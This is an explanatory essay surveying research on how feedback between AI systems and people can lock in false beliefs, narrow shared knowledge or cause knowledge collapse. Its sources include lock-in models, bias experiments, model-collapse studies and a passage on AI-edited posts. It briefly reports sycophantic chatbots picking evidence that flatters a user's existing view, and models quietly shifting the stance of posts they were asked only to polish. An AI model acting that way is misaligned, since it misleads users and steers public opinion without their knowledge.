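Suppose a hundred of the hotel's guests write in online reviews that the station is fifteen minutes away, because the receptionist told them so. The receptionist reads the reviews and takes them as a hundred confirmations, although they all repeat the receptionist's own guess and nobody has timed the walk. From then on the receptionist answers "definitely fifteen", and guests who would have questioned the old answer accept the new one.

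*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that users tend to see a chatbot as an objective third party, although it was trained on the opinions of people like them. Developers in turn treat users' preferences as an independent guide to the truth, although earlier chatbots helped to shape those preferences.

Feedback can also reinforce a belief within a single conversation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who reasons perfectly but asks a sycophantic chatbot for evidence. The chatbot picks examples that fit what the user already suspects, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. Each example raises the user's confidence without adding any information. A population of such users gets no closer to the truth, even as each member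 becomes more certain of what they already believed. For the whole population to settle on the same error, the feedback has to pass through something that everyone shares.

### The lock-in model

In the model that Qiu and colleagues built, the shared channel is a single AI, and everyone reasons correctly except for the double counting. One AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each of them takes a fresh measurement, with a random error of variance *σ*². Precision is the inverse of variance, and it indicates how much confidence the evidence deserves. After *t* rounds, a person's own measurements have a combined precision of

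*p*(*t*) = *t*/*σ*²

so ten measurements deserve ten times the confidence of one.

Each person also hears the AI's overall estimate and combines it with their own. They weight it by the confidence that comes with it, multiplied by a trust level *λ*₂. A trust level of 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 counts it at a tenth. The AI does the same with the estimates of all *N* − 1 people, using a trust level *λ*₁, which stands for how strongly training pulls the AI towards its users' beliefs. People do not talk to one another. Writing *q* for total confidence:

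*q*(person, *t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + *λ*₂ × *q*(AI, *t*)

*q*(AI, *t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *q*(person, *t*)

The mistake is in these additions. A person ought to subtract whatever part of the AI's estimate came from their own earlier reports, but they see only the final figure and cannot tell. Putting the first equation into the second shows what happens to the AI's confidence over two rounds, one for its estimate to reach people and one for it to come back:

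*q*(AI, *t* + 2) = *p*(*t* + 2) + (*N* − 1)*λ*₁ × *p*(*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ × *q*(AI, *t*)

The first two terms come from real measurements. The last is the AI's own earlier confidence, returned by its users. If (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is less than 1, that confidence shrinks each time it passes from the AI to its users and back, so the measurements dominate and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while the confidence from measurements grows only in proportion to time. New evidence then counts for less and less until the estimate stops moving, and the probability that it stops at exactly the right value is zero.

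With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101 and lock-in requires 100 × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ to exceed 1. If the two trust levels are equal, lock-in occurs when each is above 0.1. When both are 0.11, the echo grows by a factor of 1.21 every two rounds. After 100 rounds it has grown about 13,800 times, whereas a person's own evidence has grown a hundredfold. When both are 0.09, the echo shrinks by a factor of 0.81 every two rounds, and the echoes add up to about 5.3 times the original signal. Everyone becomes too confident, but the estimate still converges on the truth.

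In this result, "false" means only that an estimate isn't exactly right. At a trust level of 0.11, the frozen estimate mostly reflects the first twenty or so rounds. If people's errors are independent, its error will typically be about 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement. A hundred guests who each misjudge the walk by about four minutes would lock in an answer about seven seconds off.

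Lock-in does more harm when the early measurements share an error and better ones come later. If everyone first judged the distance from the same misleading map, the belief could become fixed before anybody timed the walk. A fixed belief would also stay the same if the facts changed, for example if roadworks added ten minutes. The model explains how a shared error could last, but not how it arises.

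### One hundred simulated people and an authority

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people held opinions on four questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The questions included whether population decline is good for future young people and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and announced a summary, and the people revised their opinions according to a preset level of trust. Their instructions described the authority as an expert, but its only information came from their opinions.

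A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and bunched around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Opinions on all four topics ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held across eight runs. Plain averaging would have left the Ginsburg group near 0.5, so something in how the model summarises or revises opinions must have pushed the group towards an extreme.

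None of the four questions has a ground truth, so the simulation shows that opinions can converge and become extreme, but not that they can become less accurate. It also introduced no new facts during its 200 rounds, and Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include them. They found that real users' messages became less varied after some updates to ChatGPT's models, though they call that evidence preliminary.

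### An AI that learns more from some people than from others

Lock-in works through growing overconfidence, but *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feedback loop can distort shared belief even when confidence plays no part, if the AI gives some people's beliefs too much weight. The paper starts from the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread. Each person receives only one piece of private evidence, at the start. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear, and eventually they all agree.

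Since each piece of evidence is equally good, the best the group can do is agree on the simple average of them all. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief the group actually settles on. Acemoglu and colleagues then add an AI with output *a*:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ* × *a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) × *m*(*t*)

new belief of a person = (1 − *β*) × (average of the beliefs they hear) + *β* × *a*(*t*)

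Here *m*(*t*) is the average of people's current beliefs, weighted by how much each group contributes to the training data. The persistence *ρ* is the share of its old output that the AI keeps at each update, so a low *ρ* means fast retraining. The reliance *β* is the weight a person gives the AI.

Suppose 80 people start out believing 10 and 20 people believing 20, so the best shared answer is 12. Everyone listens equally to everyone, and without an AI they would all reach 12 after one round. Now add an AI whose training data give the majority 95 per cent of the weight instead of 80, perhaps because its members post more online. The AI's first output is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20, or 10.5. With a reliance of 0.3 and a persistence of 0.7, the AI and the people then pull each other together:

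| Round | AI's output | People's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.50 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 10.95 | 11.55 |
| 3 | 11.13 | 11.37 |
| Final | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The group settles on 11.25, a learning gap of 0.75 where there would otherwise have been none. If the AI had weighted the groups 80 to 20, its first output would have been 12, and nobody's belief would have moved from there.

This example shows only the distortion from training weights. Fast retraining helps here, so the example can't show that it is dangerous. With a persistence of 0.1, the group settles on about 11.6, because the AI soon picks up the correct average from the people around it.

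### Fast retraining in a divided society

The result about speed requires groups whose members listen mostly to each other. In an example with the same 100 people, a link within a group is ten times as likely as a link between groups. A member of the majority then gives the minority's views only about 2 per cent of the weight, while a member of the minority gives the majority's views 29 per cent. The minority therefore moves towards the majority much faster than the reverse. Without an AI, everyone ends up near 10.8, although the best answer is still 12.

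Next, add an AI with fair training weights of 80 and 20. The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive gives these final beliefs:

| Reliance on the AI | No AI | Fast retraining (*ρ* = 0.1) | Slow retraining (*ρ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 0.3 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Majority 0.02, minority 0.9 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

When everyone uses the AI equally, it improves the shared belief whether it is retrained quickly or slowly. When mainly the minority uses it, fast retraining leaves the group further from 12 than having no AI would. The AI keeps relearning from a majority that hardly hears the minority, and passes the majority's view to minority members who have almost stopped listening to one another. A slowly retrained AI does better because it keeps more of its first output, which came from the original evidence before people had influenced each other.

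A developer can't know exactly how divided a society is or who will rely on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any training weights would shrink the learning gap for every pattern of reliance and across a range of segregation levels. They prove that a range of weights passes this test when persistence is above a threshold, and that essentially none does when it is below. An AI that is retrained fast enough to fall below the threshold can still help in particular circumstances, as it does in the first row.

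Correcting the weights is difficult even if everyone relies on the AI equally. In a society split 80 to 20 between a majority and a minority, an AI that gives the majority more than about 94 per cent of the weight always makes learning worse, and the harm grows with segregation. Giving the minority more than half the weight can help when segregation is moderate and people rely on the AI only a little. The same weighting overcorrects in a well-mixed society and also does harm in a highly segregated one.

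Acemoglu and colleagues prefer several local systems to one global system. Suppose one group knows about the local hospitals and another knows about the local job market. If one AI learns about hospitals from the first group and another learns about jobs from the second, people learn more about both topics than they would without any AI. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The advantage of local systems comes partly from the model's assumptions that each local AI learns from the right people and that those people rely on it most.

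Two simplifications limit all these results. People never see new evidence after the start, so nothing can correct their errors. They also do not choose how much to learn on their own, because Acemoglu treats the loss of incentives to learn in a separate model.

### Experiments with biased AI

Both models assume that people absorb an AI's errors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested this assumption. The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on those answers chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

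A new group of 50 people then worked with the network. For each set of faces, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3 per cent of their initial answers, rising to 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces.

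The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point lean toward "more sad" added, it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. If a network can't find any other pattern, it makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer. An AI may therefore exaggerate shared errors most on hard questions, where people's answers are least consistent.

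The bias did not grow when people took the network's place in the chain. The last group in that chain chose "more sad" 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent beforehand, a difference that chance could explain. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI but 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. Much of that gap came from whether the answers were labelled as an AI's or a person's. Participants changed their answer 32 per cent of the time when Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, and 17 per cent of the time when they presented the AI's answers as a person's.

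In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Over 30 trials, working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an increase equal to roughly 8 per cent of the algorithm's bias. In a longer follow-up, participants' bias reached 5 points. The accurate and biased algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

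Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, judging by their faces. They chose the White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing some of those pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

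These experiments cover about one round of the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. They also don't show whether the bias lasts after people stop working with the AI.

### AI that edits what people say to each other

An AI can influence people who never consult it by rewriting the posts they read. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the posts' stance, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different developers mostly shifted posts in the same direction, possibly because their training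 data overlap.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a social network in which people partly keep their original opinion and partly follow the posts they read. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI changes a post's opinion from *x* to *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*. This has the same effect as giving everyone an invisible neighbour whose opinion is always *ν*. If all users are equally stubborn and influence one another evenly, the final shift in average opinion is the effect of a single round of editing multiplied by

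(1 − *λ*)/(*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

where *λ* is now the weight that people give to their original opinion.

For example, suppose the average opinion is 0.4, the AI's fixed opinion is 0.8, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards the AI's opinion. One round of editing shifts the average by 0.04. If people give their original opinion 30 per cent of the weight, feedback multiplies that shift by about 1.9 and the average settles near 0.48. If they give it only 10 per cent, the multiplier is about 4.7 and the average settles near 0.59, above the midpoint of 0.5.

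In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect of the edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the tilt in real AI output but only simulated the change in people's opinions. Their topics are mostly matters of value with no agreed correct answer, though the same arithmetic would apply to a factual question. Unlike lock-in, the shift is limited, because people in this model never entirely abandon their initial opinion.

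A company can also set the direction of an AI's bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the "Explain this post" feature on X, formerly Twitter, which uses the chatbot Grok to add context to users' posts. They ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's context supported the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice ones. When they removed a single instruction telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

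### Populations of AI agents

In one scenario from Marchal and colleagues, AI agents spread a false story by repeating each other, without human involvement. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how readily this might happen with eight small open models. Each model started with a stated confidence in a claim, received a message with another agent's estimate, and then gave a revised estimate. The claims included popular falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

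Over 73,080 such measurements, some of the models' new estimates lay outside the range between the two figures, and some moved away from the other agent's, so the models were not just averaging the two, as people do in the DeGroot model. Most importantly, each model had a drift of its own. Even a small drift adds up. If each round raises a group's average confidence by 0.02, thirty rounds raise it by 0.6.

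Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents and ran real groups of 12 agents. The populations came to believe the falsehoods with four of the eight models and rejected them with the other four. The two smallest models raised their estimates about equally for true and false claims, which suggests that they were agreeing with whatever they heard. Llama-3.1-8B raised its estimates for true claims and lowered them for false ones. Its groups of 12 finished with an average confidence of 0.14 in the falsehoods, compared with 0.73 for groups of Qwen2.5-7B. A smaller Qwen model rejected the same falsehoods, but only because its estimates generally drifted downwards.

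Changing who talked to whom shifted a real group's final confidence in the falsehoods by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found a larger role for the network, with beliefs spreading further among tightly clustered agents. Removing an established belief was also harder than preventing it, much as in lock-in. Giving an agent a simple prior belief could protect it from adopting what its peers told it.

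These results may not carry over to the leading models. The largest model Dhayalkar tested had 9 billion parameters, and the groups of 12 discussed only two false claims. Groups that include people may also behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which networks of AI systems lost variety as they revised one another's stories, while mixed networks of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and variety.

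### Model collapse

Model collapse is a related loop that can run without changing anyone's beliefs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a decline over generations of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences that the current model wrote. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case later models in the chain cannot learn about it. After many generations, the output may cover only a narrow part of the original range.

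The worst outcomes depend on developers discarding the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the original text in each generation of a small language model, its performance fell only slightly. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. They argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data after every generation, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that some models collapse even when developers keep the old data and add to it.

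Keeping human writing in the training data does less to prevent lock-in when that writing repeats AI errors. For example, someone might learn a false claim from a chatbot and repeat it in a blog post, which is then human text containing an AI's error. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the AI trains only on human beliefs and can still distort them.

### Outside evidence and the level of trust

A guest who walks to the station finds that it takes twenty-two minutes, whatever the receptionist and the reviews say. One objection to the feedback view is that real people can observe the world in this way. The lock-in model includes such observations in every round, and above the trust threshold the echoes still outweigh them. However, people in the model never become suspicious. A guest who had timed the walk on five visits would stop believing the receptionist, and if enough guests did the same,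 trust would fall below the level that lock-in needs. Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to trust that changes slowly, but only if it stays above the threshold throughout.

There is also some evidence that people correct themselves without AI. In the first group that judged faces, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 57 per cent in the first block to 52 per cent afterwards. The feedback view is therefore weakest for things that people can check for themselves. It is more plausible for questions such as the national unemployment rate or the safety of a drug, where nearly everyone depends on reports.

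AI systems also learn from sources other than human opinion, such as tasks that a program can check. A developer who has an answer key doesn't need to learn the answer from users, so the AI's trust in users' opinions, *λ*₁, can be close to zero. This prevents lock-in however much people trust the AI. Independent evidence is not enough by itself, because the AI in the lock-in model takes its own measurements and lock-in can still occur. Questions on which developers must rely on human judgement therefore remain unprotected. Qiu and colleagues name independent capabilities and human fact-checking as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong these are.

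Another way to weaken the loop is to avoid counting repetitions of a claim as new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests models trained to take account of where reports come from. In each of three simulated rounds, the models received one report derived from an AI and between one and three human repetitions of it, none of which added evidence. The training reduced drift and two other measures of error by 65 to 77 per cent on average for one type of model, and by 79 to 91 per cent for another. Tracing reports to their source would be harder outside a simulation, because people often repeat a chatbot's answer without mentioning the chatbot.

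Lock-in may also require more trust than it appears to. An AI that gives each of 100 users a weight of only 0.1 is treating them as ten fully independent witnesses. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each voice less weight as a group grows, so a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave all its users together the weight of one witness, *λ*₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the size of the group would cancel out. Lock-in would then require *λ*₂ above 1, so people would have to trust the AI's evidence more than their own.

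Glickman and Sharot's participants changed their answers in a third of their disagreements with the AI, which suggests that people can trust an AI a good deal on a hard and unfamiliar task. But this rate doesn't measure how much weight people give to the AI's confidence, and it covers only one side of the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate the other side, which is how much users' beliefs shape the next model. Without that estimate, we can't use their lock-in threshold to tell whether today's chatbots are above or below it.

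## The view that shared knowledge shrinks even when AI answers are accurate

Suppose the hotel receptionist now gives every guest the right answer, twenty-two minutes. That figure has always come from guests who timed the walk and told the desk. But guests now have good reason to trust the receptionist, so they stop timing it. When roadworks add ten minutes a year later, nobody notices the change, and the receptionist still says twenty-two.

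On this view, a society can come to know less even when AI answers contain no falsehoods. Accurate answers give people less reason to check things, learn for themselves and add to shared knowledge. People also encounter rarer knowledge less often, because it seldom appears in AI answers. Researchers call the extreme outcome *knowledge collapse*.

### Learning as a by-product

Good decisions usually combine general knowledge with knowledge of the particular case. A doctor has to understand diseases and know the patient's symptoms. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the two as complements, meaning that each is more useful to a person who has more of the other. In the model, knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.

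The effort people put into solving their own problems also produces knowledge that others can use. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix one system, but also learns something that would help other engineers if it were posted on a public forum. The engineer gains almost nothing from that wider benefit, and so ignores it when deciding how hard to work. AI advice about the particular bug removes the main reason for the effort, so the engineer no longer learns the lesson that could have been shared.

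In the model, everyone makes two predictions in each period. One is about a quantity that is the same for everybody, which stands for general knowledge, and the other is about a quantity of their own. A prediction succeeds if it lands within 1 unit of the truth. For an estimate with precision *τ* (the inverse of its variance), the chance of success is

*G*(*τ*) = 2Φ(√*τ*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68 per cent chance and a precision of 4 gives 95 per cent. In the simplest version, a decision pays 1 if both predictions succeed and 0 otherwise. Effort *e* has a cost, so

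expected payoff = *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e*ᵅ/*α*

*Y* = *Y*₀ + *ke* + *A*

Here *X* is the precision of society's general knowledge. The precision of a person's own estimate, *Y*, adds together what they knew at the start, what they learn by effort and the AI's advice, *A*. General knowledge changes from one period to the next by

1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + *ce*) + *d*

where *c* is how much effort adds to general knowledge once society has pooled it, and *d* is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge less useful.

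The payoff multiplies the two chances, so more general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile. Better AI advice reduces the value of effort, because someone who already has a good estimate gains little by improving it. In the basic model the AI adds nothing to *X*, so when people cut back their effort, the next cohort inherits less general knowledge and has less reason to learn.

### How better advice can leave people worse off

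To see the size of these effects, take *α* = 1.2, *k* = 8, *c* = 20, *d* = 0.1 and *Y*₀ = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the long-run results follow from the model's equations:

| Precision of AI advice (*A*) | General prediction succeeds (%) | Personal prediction succeeds (%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 86 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 86 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 94 | 87 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 88 | 0.77 |
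| 2.0 | 77 | 89 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 92 | 0 |

People gain at first because they save effort, and the chance that both predictions succeed falls only from 83 to 82 per cent as *A* rises from 0 to 1. They are best off when *A* is about 1.3, but by 2.0 they are worse off than they were without AI. Above about 2.2, general knowledge eventually falls to zero however much society started with, and even excellent personal advice becomes useless. This happens even though everyone in the model behaves sensibly, because nobody has a reason to make the contributions that would sustain general knowledge.

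A collapse this complete can happen only if effort responds very strongly to its reward. The elasticity of effort, which equals 1/(*α* − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero knowledge is a trap only if this elasticity is above 4. If general knowledge falls to a hundredth of an already tiny amount, the return to effort falls to a tenth, because the chance of success near zero varies with the square root of precision. With an elasticity of 5, effort then falls to a hundred-thousandth of its former level. Maintaining the remaining knowledge takes a ten-thousandth of the former effort, so knowledge shrinks further. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to a thousandth, which is enough for knowledge to recover.

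An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that halving the return to learning cuts effort by fifteen-sixteenths. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the actual elasticity. Below 4, better advice still erodes general knowledge, and very accurate advice still makes people worse off, but there is no tipping point.

### Pooling knowledge and limiting accuracy

One remedy in the model is to pool more of what people learn, which always raises the payoff and lets AI become more accurate before shared knowledge collapses. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. In large communities, though, each tenfold increase in pooling raises the level of AI accuracy that triggers collapse by only about the same fixed amount. The model also assumes that pooling does not distort what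 people know, unlike the AI aggregation model, in which a single global system can do worse than several local ones.

The other remedy is to deliberately limit the accuracy of AI advice. A regulator would first withhold the advice until people had rebuilt general knowledge past the tipping point, then allow it with enough random noise to keep its accuracy at the best level (about 1.3 in the example).

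It is hard to imagine anyone capping AI accuracy. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that no developer wants to make its product worse, that accuracy has too many dimensions for a single cap, and that governments would struggle to check compliance across borders. They think limits could work in particular professions, some of which already restrict how members give advice, but they put more hope in pooling.

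### What the model leaves out

Kallel and El Louadi list the infeasible remedy as one of five structural faults, the most serious of which is the unmeasured elasticity. They expect the elasticity to vary widely, since licences, liability and pride in their work keep doctors and engineers learning whatever a machine can tell them. They object that the model's two fixed categories of knowledge leave out new skills that AI may create, such as judging a machine's output. They also recall a long line of false alarms, beginning with Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. That record should lower confidence in a new alarm, though they concede that earlier tools mostly stored or spread the results of reasoning, whereas AI can replace the reasoning.

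Their remaining objection is that AI can produce general knowledge. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted protein structures that any biologist can use. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this with an extension of their model in which AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but better advice still reduces it. They do not model the case where the same progress in AI improves both its advice and its discoveries. Whether general knowledge would then grow or shrink depends on which improves faster.

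Evidence that people are contributing less comes mainly from Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Programmers still had problems to solve, so they must have solved more of them elsewhere. If they moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis, some of it may still reach other people. Programmers could also spend the time they save on easy questions on harder ones whose answers benefit everyone. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's central mechanism would fail if this happened systematically.

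In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same age and has the same motives. Real societies have overlapping generations, including older experts whose main activity is teaching, editing and correcting. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers. Some anthropologists think humans live so long past childbearing age because grandmothers help raise children. AI advice doesn't remove the older experts' reason for working, because they never did this work to help with a case of their own.

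In the numerical example with *A* at 2.5, general knowledge falls to zero. If a group of experts contributes a steady tenth of what the whole population contributed before AI, the general prediction succeeds 84 per cent of the time and the payoff returns to 0.77. If the experts contribute only a hundredth, the prediction still succeeds 61 per cent of the time. The total collapse therefore depends on assuming that nobody keeps contributing for other reasons, which is false of universities and many professions today.

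It may be closer to the truth in forty years, because if AI takes over the tasks on which novices learn, fewer of them will become experts. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Ide on how automating entry-level jobs interrupts the passing on of unwritten skills. Robbins also cites Ide's work, as a sign that Acemoglu and colleagues should have modelled the generations separately.

### Peterson's missing tails

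An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), models the loss of variety. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose to pay for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The AI samples come from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which covers a little over half of the distribution. The public's picture of the truth comes from the latest 100 samples, and people earn more when their sample improves that picture.

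Peterson measured the gap between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when AI samples were 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. People who learned quickly from past rewards did better, because they noticed that neglected ideas had become valuable and paid to find them.

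In Peterson's model, the narrowing got worse over time only when new generations replaced old ones and mistook the range of ideas they inherited for the full range. Without that turnover, the tails thinned and then stabilized. Generations help in Robbins's argument because newcomers have elders who remember what the public picture leaves out, whereas Peterson's newcomers know only that picture.

Peterson also ran a small test in which two real models, Phi-2 and Llama2-13b, each listed twenty languages a hundred times. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and about 68 million speak Italian. Every list could have been correct. The news site The Decoder quotes Peterson's example of a chatbot that answers "monetary policy" when someone asks what causes inflation. The answer leaves out the other causes, even though it isn't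 a hallucination.

### Measuring the variety of AI answers

A team led from the University of Copenhagen has since measured this narrowing on a much larger scale in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025). They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025. The 155 topics included nuclear weapons, free speech, K-pop, and people and events from 12 countries. They used 200 prompts for each topic, such as a request for an essay. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that meant the same thing.

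They then scored variety with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. If a source makes four claims equally often, *D* is 4. If one claim takes up 70 per cent of its output and the other three 10 per cent each, *D* is about 2.6, so the source is only as varied as one that makes 2.6 claims equally often. The baseline for comparison was up to 40 pages from a Google search on the topic.

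Every model scored below search. The best, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for search, so search was 18.7 per cent more varied. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7 per cent less varied than search, but the correct figure is about 16 per cent.) The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the others. But most model families had become more varied over time, especially GPT-5 and Gemma 3, so the models were moving away from collapse.

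Retrieval helped considerably, raising the average score from about 940 when models answered from memory to about 1,600 when the same models could draw on passages from the top 20 search results. That closed 30 per cent of the gap with search. The benefit was greater for topics from countries where the search results were themselves more varied, such as the United States. The benefit also depends on what the web contains. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that software that detects AI text would not flag an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's answer. A later search could feed that article back to the model as a source.

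Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. Invented details count as variety, so a model could raise its score by hallucinating. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so repeat themselves, but the smaller models could also have scored higher because they made more errors. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by considering only valid answers. In the two fields they tested, leading models often repeated a few standard answers when many others were just as valid.

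The comparison also pools everything on dozens of web pages and in hundreds of AI responses. Someone who reads only the first search result may see less variety than someone who asks a chatbot three questions.

### Passing on truths and knowing why they are true

Commuters cross a bridge without knowing why it stands up. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) treats this as normal, because nobody has time to check more than a fraction of what they believe. The commuters' confidence is justified because it comes from a reliable source, a kind of justification philosophers call *reliabilist*. Engineers also have what Hila calls *reflective knowledge*, meaning that they understand the reasons behind the building standards and can change them when materials or evidence change. A society needs both, since reliable sources spread knowledge but only people who understand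 the reasons can correct and extend it.

Hila argues that a language model reliably passes on what people have already worked out but has no access to the reasons behind it. This reliability becomes a problem because students and professionals who can always get the right answer have less incentive to learn why it is right. If enough people stop learning why answers are right, fewer can spot a mistake or revise a standard, and the AI has a smaller supply of well-tested material to draw on.

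The part of this argument about machines is less convincing now. AI systems can prove theorems in a form that a program can check line by line, so at least in mathematics they can supply the reasons along with the result. But the part about people doesn't depend on what machines can do, because even a good proof gives nobody reflective knowledge if nobody reads it.

Hila also describes how the decline might stop itself. If reliable knowledge stagnated because too many people had handed their reasoning to AI, reasoning would become valuable again and some people would return to it. Peterson's model includes the same effect. A related result concerns Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off in a changing world, because copied information goes out of date. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated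 a population that could also copy from an AI, and the paradox persisted unless people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, scarce general knowledge makes learning *less* rewarding. Which account is closer to reality probably depends on whether people can tell that something has gone wrong. A guest who misses a train knows at once that the receptionist's figure is out of date. But when a patient recovers slowly, the patient and a doctor who has forgotten the principles behind the treatment may never suspect that it is outdated.

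### Narrow knowledge and false belief

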